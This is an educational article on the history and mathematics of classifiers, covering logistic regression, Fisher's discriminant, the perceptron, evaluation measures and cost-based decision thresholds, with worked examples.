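# Classifiers from linear models to neural networks, and the decision models of 2026

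## What a classifier does

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, usually after learning from examples. A spam filter, for example, classifies each email as "spam" or "not spam". Banks use classifiers to flag card payments that may be fraudulent, and online shops use them to send customers' messages to the right desk. Statisticians devised the first classifiers in the 1930s, for inputs described by a few measurements. Engineers have since built classifiers from large neural networks, which can take in raw text or images. Since September 2026, companies have also sold "decision models", which read a text and some questions about it and return probabilities over preset answers.

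Nearly all classifiers turn the input into numbers, combine the numbers into a score, convert the score into a probability and compare the probability with a threshold. Other software then acts on the result.

### From a message to an action

Suppose a bank receives the message "I was charged twice, I need a refund", and its support software must decide whether to open a refund request. A programmer could write a rule that opens one whenever the word "refund" appears. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that such rules are fragile because situations change and the clues in a text interact in ways that people struggle to write down. For example, "don't" in front of a word can reverse its meaning. A learned classifier uses similar clues but attaches a number to each.

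Those clues are the classifier's *features*, meaning measurable properties of the input. The example uses only two, the counts of the words "refund" and "charged" in the message. Both counts are 1 here. The classifier ignores everything else in the message, including "twice", which a human reader would find informative.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

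$$\text{score} = 1.2 \times \text{count("refund")} + 0.8 \times \text{count("charged")} - 1.5$$

A larger weight makes a feature count for more, and a negative weight would make it evidence against the class. The constant at the end, called the bias or intercept, is the score of a message that contains neither word. The sum for the customer's message is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5.

A score of this kind can be any number, positive or negative, so it cannot yet serve as a probability. The *sigmoid* function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

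$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With z = 0.5 the result is about 0.62. A message with "refund" alone scores −0.3 and gets 0.43, and one with neither word scores −1.5 and gets 0.18. A score of exactly 0 gives 0.5.

The sigmoid also gives the weights an exact meaning, because it makes the score the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of the class divided by the probability of its opposite. Each extra "refund" in a message adds 1.2 to the score, so it multiplies the odds of a refund request by e to the power 1.2, or about 3.3, whatever the other words are.

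The software then compares the probability with a *decision threshold*, and acts as if the input belongs to the class if the probability is above it. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.5, a probability of 0.62 is enough for the software to open a refund request. If the bank sets it at 0.7, the same message goes to a human clerk instead. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used free machine learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the problem of deciding how to act on it. It compares the first to asking how likely rain is tomorrow, and the second to asking whether to take an umbrella. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be determined from the model's weights.

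Two words are too few for a good classifier. "My payment went out twice, please give my money back" contains neither word and gets 0.18. "You charged me correctly, I don't want a refund" contains both, so it has the same features as the original complaint and gets the same score, 0.62. No threshold can separate that message from the complaint.

The usual remedy was to add features. Jurafsky and Martin describe a film review classifier with six: the number of positive words from a fixed list, the number of negative words, whether "no" occurs, the number of pronouns such as "I" and "you", whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. The count of positive words has a weight of 2.5 and the count of negative words a weight of −5.0. The arithmetic is the same as in the refund example, with more terms. Their sample review calls a film hokey and second-rate but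 its cast great, and the classifier gives it a 0.70 probability of being positive.

### More than two classes

A bank will want to sort its messages into more than refund requests and everything else. It might add "lost card" and "exchange rate" as classes. The model then needs a separate set of weights for each class, and so produces one score per class. The *softmax* function turns a list of K scores into K probabilities that add up to 1:

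$$\text{softmax}(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a message scores 0.5 for "refund request", −1.0 for "lost card" and 0.2 for "exchange rate", softmax gives about 0.51, 0.11 and 0.38. Raising one score lowers the probabilities of the other classes, even when their scores don't change.

Softmax suits questions where exactly one of several classes is right. The sigmoid suits yes-or-no questions, and also cases where several labels can hold at once. For example, a message can be both a refund request and a complaint, so the software applies a separate sigmoid to each question. When there are two classes and one always has a score of 0, softmax reduces to the sigmoid. Large language models also use softmax. Jurafsky and Martin observe that predicting the next word amounts to classification, with one class for every word in the vocabulary.

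### Where the weights come from

The weights 1.2 and 0.8 are round numbers for illustration. In practice, a learning algorithm finds the weights from *labelled data*, here past messages that somebody has marked with the right class. The part of the data the algorithm learns from is called the *training set*.

For each training message the algorithm computes a probability p and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for a refund request and 0 for anything else. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have shrunk the gap:

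$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \,(y - p)\, x$$

Here x is the value of the feature and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the customer's message has the label 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the gap is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so both weights rise by about 0.04, to 1.24 and 0.84. The constant behaves like the weight of a feature that always equals 1, so it rises to −1.46. The same message now gets 0.65 instead of 0.62. A message with the label 0 would move the weights and the constant the other way, and they settle after many passes over many messages.

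All of this depends on labels, which take work to produce. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 customer messages to a bank, each labeled with one of 77 classes. *RuleChef* (2026), a paper on sorting text with rules that people can edit, gives "exchange rate" as a class that keywords can find and "beneficiary not allowed" as a harder one. Some classes overlap or depend on more than single words. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to the class for lost cards. "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to the class for linking an existing card, although the words "my lost card" appear in both.

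The people who label such messages also make mistakes. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes that Ying and Thomas criticised the accuracy of some BANKING77 labels in 2022. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns the errors, and wrong labels in a test set cause correct answers to be marked as wrong.

### Why the test uses unseen examples

A program that stored every training message with its label and looked up the answer would always be right on the training set, but it would have nothing to look up for a new message. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* uses this case to explain *overfitting*, in which a model fits the examples it trained on and fails on others. The standard safeguard is to hold back part of the labelled data from training as a *test set* and measure performance only there. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls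 this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

A test set becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between classifiers. If a developer tries fifty versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck, because the developer used the same data to choose it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Developers usually set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, for comparing versions. When labelled data is scarce, they may instead use cross-validation, in which they cut the training data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and check on the tenth, and repeat until they have checked on every part.

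A fixed test set makes it possible to measure how much more labels improve a classifier. Casanueva and colleagues trained one of their BANKING77 classifiers on ten examples per class, then on thirty, then on the full training set. It classified 85.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% of the test messages correctly. Even the smallest training set contained 770 labelled messages, and the classifier also benefited from building on models pretrained on large general collections of text.

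A score like this depends on the test set as well as the classifier. In the *RuleChef* experiments, a large language model scored over 98% on BANKING77, but the test used only 200 messages from 25 of the 77 classes, and fewer classes leave fewer ways to go wrong. We can't tell from the two results how much of the improvement comes from the better model and how much from the easier test.

### Counting the mistakes

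The percentages so far are *accuracy*, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Accuracy can mislead badly when one class is rare, and the classic demonstration is older than computers. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. Each forecast put a region into one of two classes, tornado or no tornado. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the counts:

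| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. A critic soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, though such forecasts would have been useless. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that hardly anyone had studied how to grade forecasts before 1880, which may be why Finley used accuracy, the obvious measure.

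Two other measures ignore the 2,680 easy cases. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's positive calls that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}} = \frac{28}{28 + 72} = 28\%$$

*Recall* is the share of the real positives that the classifier finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}} = \frac{28}{28 + 23} = 55\%$$

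The forecaster who never forecasts a tornado has a recall of zero. People who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Finley's F1 is 0.37.

In practice, one class is often much rarer than the others. *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, uses a dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A program that approved every transaction would be 99.8% accurate.

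Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Google explains in its machine-learning course that a higher threshold tends to reduce false positives and add false negatives. If the threshold of the two-word refund model rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the software no longer opens a request for the customer who said "I don't want a refund", but it also stops opening one for the customer who was charged twice.

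With more than two classes, each class has its own precision and recall, and the overall figures depend on how these are averaged. Jurafsky and Martin describe a classifier that sorts email into urgent, normal and spam, with precisions of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.86. The plain average is 0.60. Pooling all the decisions before computing precision gives 0.73, because spam is the most frequent class and so counts for more. If the urgent messages matter most, 0.73 is misleadingly high, since precision on them is only 0.42.

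None of these measures checks the probabilities. A classifier is well *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. In the example from scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the cases given a probability near 0.8 should belong to the class. A classifier can be accurate and still badly calibrated, for instance if it gives 0.99 to cases of which only 90% belong to the class. The sigmoid guarantees only a number between 0 and 1, so the 0.62 for the customer's message is worth trusting only if somebody has checked the classifier's probabilities against outcomes.

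People did much of the work in this example before the software computed anything. They decided that "refund request" was a class worth having, read old messages and marked which ones were refund requests, picked "refund" and "charged" as the words to count, and set the threshold at 0.5. We can ask who supplies the classes, labelled examples, features and threshold for every classifier since the 1930s.

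## Linear classifiers, 1936 to 1969

People who studied flowers, insecticides, consumer loans and the brain all arrived at the weighted sum of features between 1936 and 1960, often with little contact between them. The statistician Ronald Fisher's features were four measurements that a botanist had chosen, while the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt chose his at random. By the end of the 1960s it was clear that the choice of features greatly affected what a linear classifier could do.

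### Fisher's discriminant

*The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936) lists the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 irises, fifty from each of three species. The botanist Edgar Anderson had collected the data. To distinguish two species, Fisher computed a single number for each flower, a weighted sum of its four measurements.

Weights that push the average scores of two species far apart are no use if they also scatter the flowers within each species. Fisher therefore looked for the weights that make the distance between the averages as large as possible relative to the spread within a species:

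$$\text{separation}(w) = \frac{|w \cdot (m_A - m_B)|}{\sqrt{w^T S\, w}}$$

Here m_A and m_B are the average measurements of the two species, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how the measurements vary, alone and together, within a species. The best weights are proportional to S⁻¹(m_A − m_B), so one calculation gives them without trial and error. A measurement tends to get a large weight if the species differ on it, if it varies little within a species and if it doesn't repeat what the other measurements show.

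Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, reworks the data with a later version of the method that handles three species at once. The score is:

$$0.83 \times \text{sepal length} + 1.53 \times \text{sepal width} - 2.20 \times \text{petal length} - 2.81 \times \text{petal width}$$

The paper omits the minus sign on the last weight, but the species separate only when it is included. The average setosa flower scores about 5.5, the average versicolor −3.9 and the average virginica −7.9, with a standard deviation of about 1 within each species. Assigning each flower to the species with the nearest average score classifies 148 of the 150 correctly. The weights were calculated from these same flowers, so this is an optimistic estimate of the method's accuracy.

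When Mardia used only the two sepal measurements, Fisher's rule classified 117 flowers correctly. Three other methods classified between 119 and 127 correctly, even though they included a kernel classifier and a classification tree, both much more flexible and developed decades later. Accuracy on these flowers depended far more on the petal measurements than on the method.

Fisher's technique soon spread beyond botany. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, lists uses such as telling the two sexes apart and separating plants with more desirable offspring from those with less desirable offspring. In 1941 the economist David Durand applied the technique to consumer loans in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, a study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. His classes were good and bad loans, and his features were facts about the borrower,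 such as occupation and how long the borrower had held a job. Durand used the formula only for research, not to approve or refuse loans. The labels came from lenders' records and covered only people who had received a loan, so nobody could check how refused applicants would have done.

### Logistic regression

To turn Fisher's score into a probability, a statistician has to assume something about how the measurements are distributed, usually that they follow a bell curve. Logistic regression, which came out of experiments with poisons, produces a probability directly.

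Researchers who tested insecticides gave batches of insects different doses and counted the dead. They needed a curve for the share killed, which rises from 0 to 1 with the dose. In the 1930s they settled on the probit, which assumes that each insect has its own tolerance and that tolerances follow a bell curve. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) describes how Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed the logistic curve as an alternative in 1944. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had devised this curve, the sigmoid of the refund example, a century earlier to describe population growth. Berkson coined the word "logit" for the logarithm of the odds, and colleagues derided him for it.

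The two curves are almost indistinguishable in practice. Berkson's critics objected that no theory of tolerances supported the logit, while its supporters could point out that it was much easier to calculate by hand. The statistician David Cox made the dispute matter less by treating the logistic curve as a general tool for yes-or-no outcomes in *The Regression Analysis of Binary Sequences* (1958) and later work, replacing the dose with a weighted sum of any number of features.

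According to *Logistic Regression, a review* (Houwelingen and Cessie, 1988), several lines of work came together in a 1966 paper by Cox. That paper showed that the theory from poison tests also applied to discriminant analysis and to medical studies that compare patients with healthy people.

The two-word refund model is a logistic regression. To find its weights, statisticians usually maximise the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to everything that actually happened:

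$$L(w) = \prod_i p_i^{\,y_i}\,(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}$$

If the model gives a message a probability of 0.62, the message contributes 0.62 to the product L when its label is 1 and 0.38 when its label is 0. In practice people maximise the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum. The slope of that sum with respect to a weight is the total of (y − p)x over all the examples, which is why the training rule for the refund model moves each weight by a small multiple of (y − p)x.

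The likelihood is also why we can read p as a probability and not just a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that 100 past messages have identical features and that 62 of them were refund requests. The model must give them all the same p, so their likelihood is p⁶²(1 − p)³⁸. Its logarithm is −69.3 if p is 0.5, −66.4 if p is 0.62 and −94.0 if p is 0.9. The maximum is at exactly 0.62, the actual share of refund requests. Raising p to 0.9 makes the 62 refund requests more likely but the other 38 messages much less likely.

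However, the model can't choose p separately for every combination of features, because the log odds have to be a weighted sum. If that assumption is wrong, some groups of messages get probabilities that are too high and others get ones that are too low. At the maximum of the likelihood, the average predicted probability still equals the share of positives in the training data, so checking only the average would miss the problem.

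Berkson opposed maximum likelihood and spent decades arguing for a different way to fit the curve. Cramer concludes that Berkson won acceptance for the logit but lost the argument over fitting once computers had removed the burden of calculation.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958) came to the weighted sum from psychology. *The Perceptron* sets out a theory of how a brain might store what it has seen by changing connections instead of storing images. Its design has a "retina" of light sensors, a set of association units and a set of response units. Each association unit receives signals from a few randomly chosen sensors and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A response unit then computes a weighted sum of the signals from the association units and gives an answer. The association units are the classifier's features, and no person designs them.

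Publicity for the perceptron began before the machine was built. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The same month, the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced that Rosenblatt had demonstrated a system that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", but also reported that the pilot machine was about a year from completion. At the press demonstration, a program simulating a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

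The phrase about human training had some basis. Rosenblatt reports simulations in which the program received a random mix of two dissimilar kinds of pattern, without corrections, and still came to give one answer for each kind. Two kinds of pattern are far simpler than "surroundings", though. Rosenblatt's paper also made more careful claims than the publicity did. He wrote that the perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of one on the right, but that "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things. He thought this would take a system "more advanced in principle". Rosenblatt (1962) calls the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model".

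His team built the machine, the Mark 1. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), it had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Small motors turned the dials that held the weights, and the machine filled a room.

The learning rule for which people remember the perceptron dates from 1960. In the 1958 paper, learning mostly meant strengthening whichever units were active. Under the later rule, the weights change only when the answer is wrong:

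$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(t - o)\,x$$

Here t is the correct answer and o is the machine's answer, each either 0 or 1. The rule has the same form as the one for logistic regression, but uses o in place of the probability p.

A short run shows it at work. The task is the AND function, whose answer is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The perceptron answers 1 if its score is above 0, all weights start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the four inputs come in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). At first every score is 0, so every answer is 0, and only (1,1) is wrong. The correction adds 1 to both weights and to the constant. Now (0,0) scores 1 and is wrong too, so the constant falls by 1, and the two weights stay as they are because both inputs were 0. The run continues like this:

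| Pass | Inputs answered wrongly | Weights and constant after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 2, 1, −1 |
| 4 | (1,0), (1,1) | 2, 2, −1 |
| 5 | (0,1) | 2, 1, −2 |
| 6 | none | 2, 1, −2 |

The perceptron stopped making mistakes after ten. It wasn't obvious that the corrections would ever stop, since each one can spoil an answer that was right before. Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's best-known critic, told an interviewer that he did not at first believe Rosenblatt's claim that they would. Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved it, and many others re-proved it. The short proof that textbooks still use comes from the mathematician Albert Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963), a report for the Stanford Research Institute.

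The theorem needs one condition, that the classes are *linearly separable*. This means that some set of weights classifies every example correctly with room to spare. Write the label of each example as s, either +1 or −1, and count the constant as the weight of a feature that always equals 1. The condition is then that there are weights u, of total length 1, and a positive number γ such that

$$s\,(u \cdot x) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every example}$$

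The number γ is the *margin*, a measure of how far the closest example lies from the boundary. Let R be the length of the longest x. If the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, each correction adds s·x to them. After M corrections, two things hold:

$$u \cdot w \ge M\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|w\|^2 \le M R^2$$

The left inequality is true because every correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of u. The right one is true because the perceptron corrects only when w is wrong about x or undecided, so x never points the same way as w and the squared length can't grow by more than R². As u has length 1, u·w can't be larger than the length of w. So Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives

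$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

For the AND function, R² is 3 and the best possible γ² is 1/17, so the bound is 51 mistakes, compared with ten in the run above. The bound does not depend on the number or order of the examples, but it is of limited practical use because γ is unknown before training. After a million mistakes, someone training a perceptron can't tell whether the margin is tiny or the classes aren't separable, in which case the corrections never end.

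### Adaline and the first text classifiers

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built a similar device, about the size of a small suitcase, at Stanford University in 1960. They called it Adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron". Olazaran notes that they later changed "neuron" to "element", after neural networks had become unpopular.

Its learning rule minimises the average squared difference, over all the examples, between the label and the raw score, before the threshold turns that score into an answer. This rule differs from the other two on the refund message, which has a score of 0.5 and a label of 1. The last column shows what would happen if the message's score were 3.

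| Rule | What it compares with the label | Gap at score 0.5 | Gap at score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | the answer, 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | the probability | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Adaline | the raw score | 0.5 | −2 |

The perceptron changes its weights only when it misclassifies a message. Adaline also adjusts them when the classification is correct, and lowers them if the score is above its target. But Adaline's error changes smoothly with the weights, and researchers in the 1980s used this property to extend the rule to networks with several layers.

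Text came next. M. E. Maron, in *Automatic Indexing* (1961), sorted abstracts of computing papers into 32 subject classes. He chose 90 "clue words" and counted how often each one occurred in the labelled abstracts of each class. From these counts he estimated how probable each class was for a new abstract:

$$\log P(\text{class} \mid \text{words}) = \log P(\text{class}) + \sum_{\text{words}} \log P(\text{word} \mid \text{class}) + \text{constant}$$

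The calculation treats the words within a class as independent, which they aren't. Its logarithm is again a weighted sum, with weights that come from counting. Maron's method classified about 85% of the abstracts correctly when he tested it on the ones he had used for counting. On new abstracts it was right only about half the time, even among those with enough clue words.

### What a weighted sum cannot do

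The AND function is linearly separable. The XOR function, whose answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, is not. Suppose that there were weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that computed it, with the answer 1 whenever the score is above 0. The four inputs would then require:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0):&\quad b \le 0\\
(1,0):&\quad w_1 + b > 0\\
(0,1):&\quad w_2 + b > 0\\
(1,1):&\quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0
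\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no such weights exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how the weights are trained, so it applies equally to Fisher's discriminant, logistic regression, Adaline and the perceptron. More data doesn't help, and neither does moving the threshold, which only changes b. Adding a third feature x₃ that is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise does help, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5 is then positive exactly when XOR is 1. A person has to choose that feature, unless the network has a hidden layer that can learn it.

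An association unit in Rosenblatt's machine that happened to be connected to both inputs could supply x₃, so XOR on two points was never a serious obstacle for the machine. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, therefore asked the harder question of how much of the picture each unit needs as input. They define a perceptron as a weighted vote over "partial predicates", which are yes-or-no tests on the picture, and limit what each test can take as input.

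Their opening example is whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each test covers only a small region of the picture, and consider four long figures that differ only at their ends. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves it in two. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs a negative total vote for the original, and each single change must raise the votes of the tests near that end enough to make the total positive. No test covers both ends, so making both changes raises both groups of votes. The total is then even more positive, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The argument is the same as for XOR, with the ends of the figure in place of the inputs.

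The same difficulty arises when the tests may look at scattered points, as long as each looks at only a few. Minsky and Papert calculate that a perceptron judging connectedness on a grid of 100 by 100 points needs tests that each look at many hundreds of points. A modest number of random tests is unlikely to include the right ones. Minsky and Papert also argue that the convergence theorem, which proves that learning ends at some point, is of little use without a proof that it ends soon, because a machine with finitely many settings could find the right weights by trying them all. For some patterns, learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture, and the weights become too large to store.

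These results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed tests. Minsky and Papert proved no such results for networks that learn several layers. In their last chapter they gave only an intuitive judgement that extending the work to several layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting it a research problem. They criticised the hope that randomly chosen tests would work for any task, but thought that adjusting weights could be practical if somebody had matched the tests to the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

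### How far the book was to blame

In a popular account, *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks. Papert complained in *One AI or Many* (1988) that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story" in which neural networks were the natural daughter of cybernetics and computer-based AI was the artificial daughter.

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the crisis was already well under way before 1969. Minsky told him that people were getting worried by 1965, because the machines were very limited and "didn't seem to be going anywhere". The Mark 1 was in the Smithsonian by 1967, according to Lehigh University's page on Rosenblatt's book *Principles of Neurodynamics*.

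Minsky had been making his case against Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, years before *Perceptrons* was published, and Olazaran thinks these arguments had already done damage by the mid-1960s. Funding was part of the motive. Minsky said that the neural network groups were seeking money for bigger machines, and that he and Papert wanted to work out what such machines could do. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research.

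Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines the official account that the book *Perceptrons* had shown progress to be impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. He attributes this account to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival school that programmed computers with explicit rules and symbols and needed to justify its share of the funding. His method predisposes him to find social causes, and much of his evidence consists of memories some twenty years old. But the theorems alone can't explain why people gave up on networks with several layers, because the theorems did not cover them. Most plausibly, the book hastened the decline of a field that was already having problems with its machines.

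Meanwhile, statisticians used linear classifiers more and more. Cramer counted the articles in major statistical journals that contained the word "probit" or "logit". The logit overtook the probit in the early 1970s, and in 1990–94 it appeared in 311 articles, while the probit appeared in 127. The statisticians chose their features by hand, as Anderson had done with the irises.

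## Turning scores into decisions: costs, thresholds and calibration

A logistic regression produces a probability, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. Statisticians developed a theory of such decisions between 1933 and 1950, starting from hypothesis testing. In 1957 an engineer used the theory to design a machine to recognize characters, and the field of classification has used the word "decision" ever since.

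### From tests to decisions

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied what makes one statistical test better than another. They doubted that probability theory alone could show whether a particular hypothesis is true, and looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. If the hypothesis is that a card payment is legitimate, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a miss.

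Neyman and Pearson compared the trade-off between the two kinds of error to Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and current views about punishment. They said mathematicians could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

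Once the investigator has fixed the rate of false alarms, however, mathematics does determine the best rule. The figures in this table are invented:

| Payment | Share of honest payments | Share of fraudulent payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, large | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| Abroad, small | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| At home, large | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| At home, small | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |

A bank that accepts false alarms on 5% of honest payments could block every large domestic payment and stop 10% of the fraud. Blocking every payment from abroad instead would cause just as many false alarms but stop 70%. The best rule starts with the kinds of payment that have the highest ratio of fraud to honest payments and works down until false alarms reach 5%. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other rule with the same false alarm rate catches more fraud.

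They also calculated how much more often a poorer rule misses a real difference. In one example, a statistician tests whether five measurements with a known average have a larger spread than expected, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the true spread is double the expected one, the best test misses the difference 42% of the time, and a test based on the ordinary sample variance misses it 49%.

Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the probability p that a classifier estimates:

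$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{fraud})}{P(x \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

The last factor is the same for every payment, so ranking payments by the ratio or by the probability gives the same order. Any threshold on one therefore corresponds to a threshold on the other.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, extended the theory from tests to decisions of any kind. The first example in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of them. Wald's formulation requires the possible decisions, the possible facts (here the share of defective goods), the loss from each decision under each possible fact, and the cost of making observations. For example, the loss from accepting the batch might be zero up to a certain share of defects and then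 rise in proportion to the excess.

A decision function, in Wald's sense, is a rule that uses the observations so far to choose either a final decision or a further observation. Its *risk* is the expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. A statistician who has probabilities for the possible facts can choose the rule with the lowest average risk, and one who has none can choose the rule with the lowest worst-case risk. Wald admitted that the loss from accepting a false scientific hypothesis may be hard to quantify. A bank can more easily estimate its loss from a disputed payment.

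### Decision functions in machines

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, applied Wald's theory to machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. The paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, appeared in 1957. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprinted it with a 1970 sequel.

In Chow's design, a magnetic head turns the printed character into an electrical signal, and the machine samples the signal at several points. Smudged ink and electrical noise make the samples differ from those of a perfect character. From the samples v, the machine works out how probable each character i is, and then computes an expected cost for every decision j that it could take:

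$$\text{expected cost of } j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, P(i \mid v)$$

Here w_ij is the cost of decision j when the character is really i. The machine can name a character or reject the input, and it takes the decision with the lowest expected cost. Different errors can have different costs. Chow pointed out that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. Rejection costs more than a correct reading and less than a wrong one.

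Engineers soon used "decision function" more narrowly, to mean the weighted sum. W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs published *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition* in 1962. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, by Griffin, King and Tunis, described a system for identifying the banks' magnetic characters that found its weights with a variant of Rosenblatt's training method. Handwriting was harder to identify. Highleyman (2017) recalls using half of his hand-printed samples to compute a linear boundary for each of the 45 pairs of digits, then testing the boundaries on the other half. The system identified 73% correctly, and Bell Labs ended the project.

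The narrower usage is still found in software. In scikit-learn, `decision_function` returns a classifier's raw score, which is not a decision in Wald's sense because it doesn't account for the cost of any action.

### What each mistake costs

With two possible actions, Chow's formula reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a message is a refund request. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, here a refund request opened for a customer who didn't want one, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Both are measured against what the right action would have cost. Opening a request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing is a mistake with probability p. Opening is therefore at least as cheap when

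$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so pounds and pence give the same answer. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. The two-word refund model never gives a message a score below 0.18, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would open a request for every message the bank receives.

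Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) set out this rule for machine learning, where standard methods aimed at accuracy and so implicitly used a threshold of 0.5. Sometimes it is right to act as if the less probable class were the true one. In Elkan's example, a bank should refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

In the example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 2% of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. A false alarm is then worse than the right action by 20 + 0.02x, and a miss by 20 + x. The bank should refuse when

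$$p \ge \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

The threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for a $100 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

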